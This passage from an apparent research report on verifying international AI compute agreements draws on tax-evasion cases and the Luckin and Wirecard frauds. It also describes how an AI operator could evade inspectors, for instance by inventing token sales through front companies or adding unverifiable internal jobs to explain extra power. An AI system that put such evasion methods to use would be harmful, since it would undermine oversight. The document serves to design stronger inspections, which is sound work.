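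The authority told a random half of these firms to expect an audit. Their suppliers then became 4.28 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, while their business customers showed no significant change. This fits the incentives, because a firm that expects an audit wants receipts for its purchases, and its suppliers then have to declare those sales. Because of delays and an earthquake, officials audited only about 27 percent of the firms, so the result is based on 2,829 trading partners.

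Token billing has a weakness similar to that of retail sales, because subscribers and free users have no reason to check the token count. Chile's method for preventing fake receipts could also be applied to token billing. Firms there may use only receipts that the tax authority has numbered and stamped in advance, and they must explain any missing number. TokenProv, the billing system described earlier, similarly requires exactly one receipt for each accepted call.

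### Correcting one record and inflating another

In 2011 and 2012 Ecuador's tax authority compared company records on a large scale for the first time. It estimated each company's revenue from what other firms reported buying from it, along with card, customs and bank records. These sources leave out most cash sales to consumers, so the estimate was a minimum. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that 24 percent of company returns declared less revenue than this minimum.

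The authority emailed almost 8,000 notices asking firms to correct their old returns. Those tax years were over, so the firms could change only what they reported. In the first round, the authority told firms there was a gap but did not give its size. In the next two rounds, it also gave the revenue it had calculated.

| | Amount not stated (2008 returns) | Amount stated (2009 and 2010 returns) |
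|---|---|---|
| Notified firms that filed a correction | 19% | 11% and 16% |
| Corrections that matched the authority's figure exactly | 6% | 39% and 35% |
| Extra revenue declared per dollar of gap, by firms that raised their revenue | $0.36 | $0.93 |

Most firms ignored the notice at little risk, because Ecuadorian law allowed prosecution only if an official had delivered the notice by hand. The authority could not afford to do that for thousands of firms.

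Firms that did respond admitted to about as much as the authority could already prove. The first round shows how much they would otherwise have withheld. The authority did not assign firms to rounds at random and changed its selection method slightly between rounds, but these differences are unlikely to explain why so many more firms later matched its figure to the dollar.

The same firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. Companies pay tax on profit, so each dollar of gap in the later rounds added only about 4 cents to taxable profit. The notices brought in about $2 million. If every firm in the last two rounds had declared the revenue the authority calculated and changed nothing else, the authority would have collected an extra $193 million.

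The new costs tended to be hard for officials to check. Firms most often added to a line called "Other Administrative Costs", and they changed production costs less often than fees for services such as legal advice. Telling real costs from false ones would have required full audits, which the automatic comparison was supposed to replace.

Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably fake. They considered whether the firms had simply made mistakes, but that is hard to believe of the 28 percent of notified firms that had originally reported no revenue, or of firms whose added costs almost exactly cancelled their added revenue. Some of the added costs may still have been real. Auditors look for unusually low profit rates, so a firm that hides some of its sales has a reason to leave out some real costs too, to look like a smaller business with a normal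 profit.

An AI operator could respond to an inspector in the same way. If the inspector at the worked site told the operator that metered power was 3.6 megawatts higher than the reported tokens would require, the operator could amend its report to include 3.6 megawatts of failed jobs and internal safety tests. These are comparable to "other administrative costs" because no customer or bank has a record of them.

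Inspectors should therefore get a complete account of the site's computing, including internal use, before they reveal what their own instruments show. If the operator has already committed to its job log, it can't later add work it left out. When inspectors ask the operator to explain a gap, they can also withhold its size and check whether the explanation accounts for all of it.

### Fake invoices that pass the match

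A tax authority could try to close this gap by accepting a cost only if the supplier has reported the same sale. Evaders usually respond by registering a company that does no business, often called a ghost firm. The ghost firm issues an invoice for goods that never existed and reports the sale, so the two records match. The buyer deducts the cost, and the ghost firm closes without paying any tax.

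Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal studied such firms in Ecuador with Dave Donaldson in *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (2023). About 5 percent of firms used ghost invoices in a given year, and the invoices made up 14 percent of those firms' purchases. Many of the invoices were for slightly less than the amount above which a payment has to go through the financial system. The buyers apparently stayed below this threshold because they knew that the financial system's record of the payment would expose them.

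India has one of the largest automated matching systems. Since January 2022, a business there can normally claim a tax credit for a purchase only if the supplier has uploaded the invoice. The finance ministry told parliament in 2025 that central tax officers had still found more than 15,000 cases of fake credits in the year to March 2025, involving about 588 billion rupees, or roughly $7 billion. Many false invoices therefore get through the match, but these totals do not show whether matching has reduced fraud, because they depend partly on how hard officials look.

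A ghost supplier is used to document a purchase that never happened. The fake customers described earlier are front companies used in a similar way, to document sales of tokens that nobody wanted. Matching the buyer's records against the seller's would not detect either scheme.

Ecuador's authority had more success pursuing the firms that had used the invoices, because those firms had real businesses and money to recover. Under an AI agreement, a front company that loses its registration is easy to replace, so the penalty would have to fall on the operator.

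### Luckin Coffee

Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in the United States, reported very fast growth in 2019. *The Big China Short* (Binder, 2020) describes how organizers who suspected false sales sent 1,510 people to record customer traffic at its stores. An anonymous report, *Luckin Coffee* (2020), presented their findings. The short seller Muddy Waters, an investment firm that profits when a company's share price falls, publicized the report in January 2020.

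The investigators filmed 620 of Luckin's 4,507 stores from opening to closing and discarded any day with more than ten minutes of video missing. The remaining 11,260 hours of video covered 981 store-days and showed an average of 230 orders per store per day. The investigators also collected 25,843 customer receipts, which showed the number of items in each order and the price paid. They compared these results with the company's figures for the third quarter of 2019.

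| Quantity | Luckin's figure | Outside estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items sold per store per day | 444 | 263 | Video and receipts |
| Average price per item | 11.2 yuan | 9.97 yuan | Receipts |
| Share of revenue from products other than fresh drinks | 23% | About 6–7% | Receipts and VAT rate |
| Advertising in the quarter | 382 million yuan | About 148 million yuan | A firm that tracks advertisements |

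Multiplying items sold by price gives daily sales per store of 4,973 yuan using Luckin's figures and 2,622 yuan using the outside estimates, which is about 47 percent lower.

The VAT comparison needed no cameras. Fresh drinks carried a VAT rate of 6 percent and packaged goods 13 percent. If packaged goods made up 23 percent of revenue, the average rate should have been

0.77 × 6 + 0.23 × 13 = 7.6 percent

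Luckin's own filing gave 6.5 percent, which implies a share of only 7 percent. The company had either exaggerated these sales to investors or underpaid its tax.

The study had weaknesses. It discarded 46 percent of the days attempted, sometimes because staff had asked the person filming to leave. It also used a count from fourth-quarter footage to judge the third quarter. *Luckin Refutes Short Seller's Fraud Allegations* (Ding, 2020) reports that another short seller defended the company. Luckin denied all the allegations. According to MarketWatch's *Luckin Coffee 'stands by its business model' after anonymous report alleges fraud*, it argued that its system automatically recorded every order and that customers paid through outside payment companies.

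The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later charged Luckin with fraud. According to the SEC's *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million Penalty to Settle Accounting Fraud Charges* (2020), the company used related parties to fabricate more than $300 million in sales. Employees allegedly hid this by inflating expenses by more than $190 million, building a fake operations database and altering bank records. Luckin settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The annual external audit uncovered the misconduct, and it is unclear how much the anonymous report contributed.

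The outside estimate was close. The SEC put the third-quarter overstatement at about 45 percent. Luckin's own investigation found roughly 0.7 billion yuan of false revenue out of 1.54 billion reported for the quarter, the same share. The anonymous report wrongly dated the start of the fraud to July 2019. The SEC's complaint, quoted in a case database at NYU, says it began no later than April, and the VAT mismatch had already appeared in the April–June quarter.

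Luckin also made a record that outsiders used to estimate its orders less reliable. Pick-up numbers rose by one with each order through the day, so anyone could estimate a store's orders by buying a coffee at opening and another at closing. In November 2019 Luckin notified store managers that the numbers would now skip at random. On 151 days when the investigators used both methods, the pick-up numbers suggested an average of 106 more orders than the video showed. An operator could inflate the serial numbers on AI requests just as easily.

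Inspectors could copy the investigators by measuring demand away from the data center. They could survey a random sample of people about how often they use a service, or ask businesses chosen from a public register what they buy. These rough estimates might expose an operator that invents nearly half of its sales, as Luckin did, but probably not one that invents 5 percent.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported large profits from business that partner firms in Asia and the Middle East supposedly handled for it. It said the proceeds were in trust accounts, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines. The accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's financial statements for years.

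To check a bank balance, an auditor normally writes to the bank and gets the reply directly. International auditing standards require the auditor to keep control of this exchange. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had not asked the Singapore bank directly between 2016 and 2018, and had instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

In April 2020 KPMG, another accounting firm, reported after a special investigation that it could not establish whether the partner business from 2016 to 2018 was real. In June, EY refused to approve the latest accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion in the trust accounts. The two Philippine banks named in the documents said Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents were false. Wirecard then said the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency.

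The balances had passed the audit because the auditor received the confirmations through people the company had chosen. The Luckin investigators, by contrast, chose the stores and days and did the filming themselves. Asking the Singapore bank directly would have taken far less work than filming 620 coffee shops, so effort does not explain why the Luckin check worked and the bank confirmations failed.

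An inspector who asks customers to confirm their token orders could be misled if the telephone numbers and email addresses come from the operator's list. The inspector should take contact details from a company register or another independent source, and confirm payments directly with the bank. These checks would expose an invented customer or a forged reply, but not a real customer who is colluding with the operator.

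### What carries over to token bills

VAT works as a cross-check because the buyer and the seller want to report different numbers, but an accomplice doesn't care about the size of the bill if the operator supplied the money. The false sales at the site in the worked example come to $2.6 million a day. At Chile's VAT rate, the operator would owe $494,000 a day on them, but a front company registered for VAT could deduct the same amount. The tax records would match, and together the two would pay no net VAT.

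Tax authorities also mostly look for sales that a firm has left out. An operator that trains models while claiming to serve customers has to invent sales, and a tax office has little reason to object when a company declares too much revenue. Inspectors could use the tax office's records, but they could not assume that it had already checked for invented sales.

The largest difference between tax authorities and treaty inspectors is legal power. A tax authority can order employers, banks and trading partners to report what they know, and punish them if they lie. Treaty inspectors often have only the access a government has agreed to give them, and a customer in a country outside the agreement would have no duty to answer. An agreement could require its members to pass laws that make banks and large customers keep records and show them to inspectors. Each government would still have to enforce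 those laws, even against companies it might be helping to cheat. Even a government acting in its own interest may find a mismatch and be unable to do much about it, as in Ecuador.

Inspectors could adopt the random audits used in Denmark without any new power over third parties. They would choose days and sites at random for a complete examination, whether or not the routine comparisons had raised an alarm. This would show how much cheating the routine comparisons miss, which inspectors can't learn from investigating alarms alone. As with replay checks, 300 clean results would still be consistent with hidden training on up to about 1 percent of site-days. With 100 sites, 1 percent is 365 site-days a year, and the prohibited run on 30 racks takes less than two site-days.
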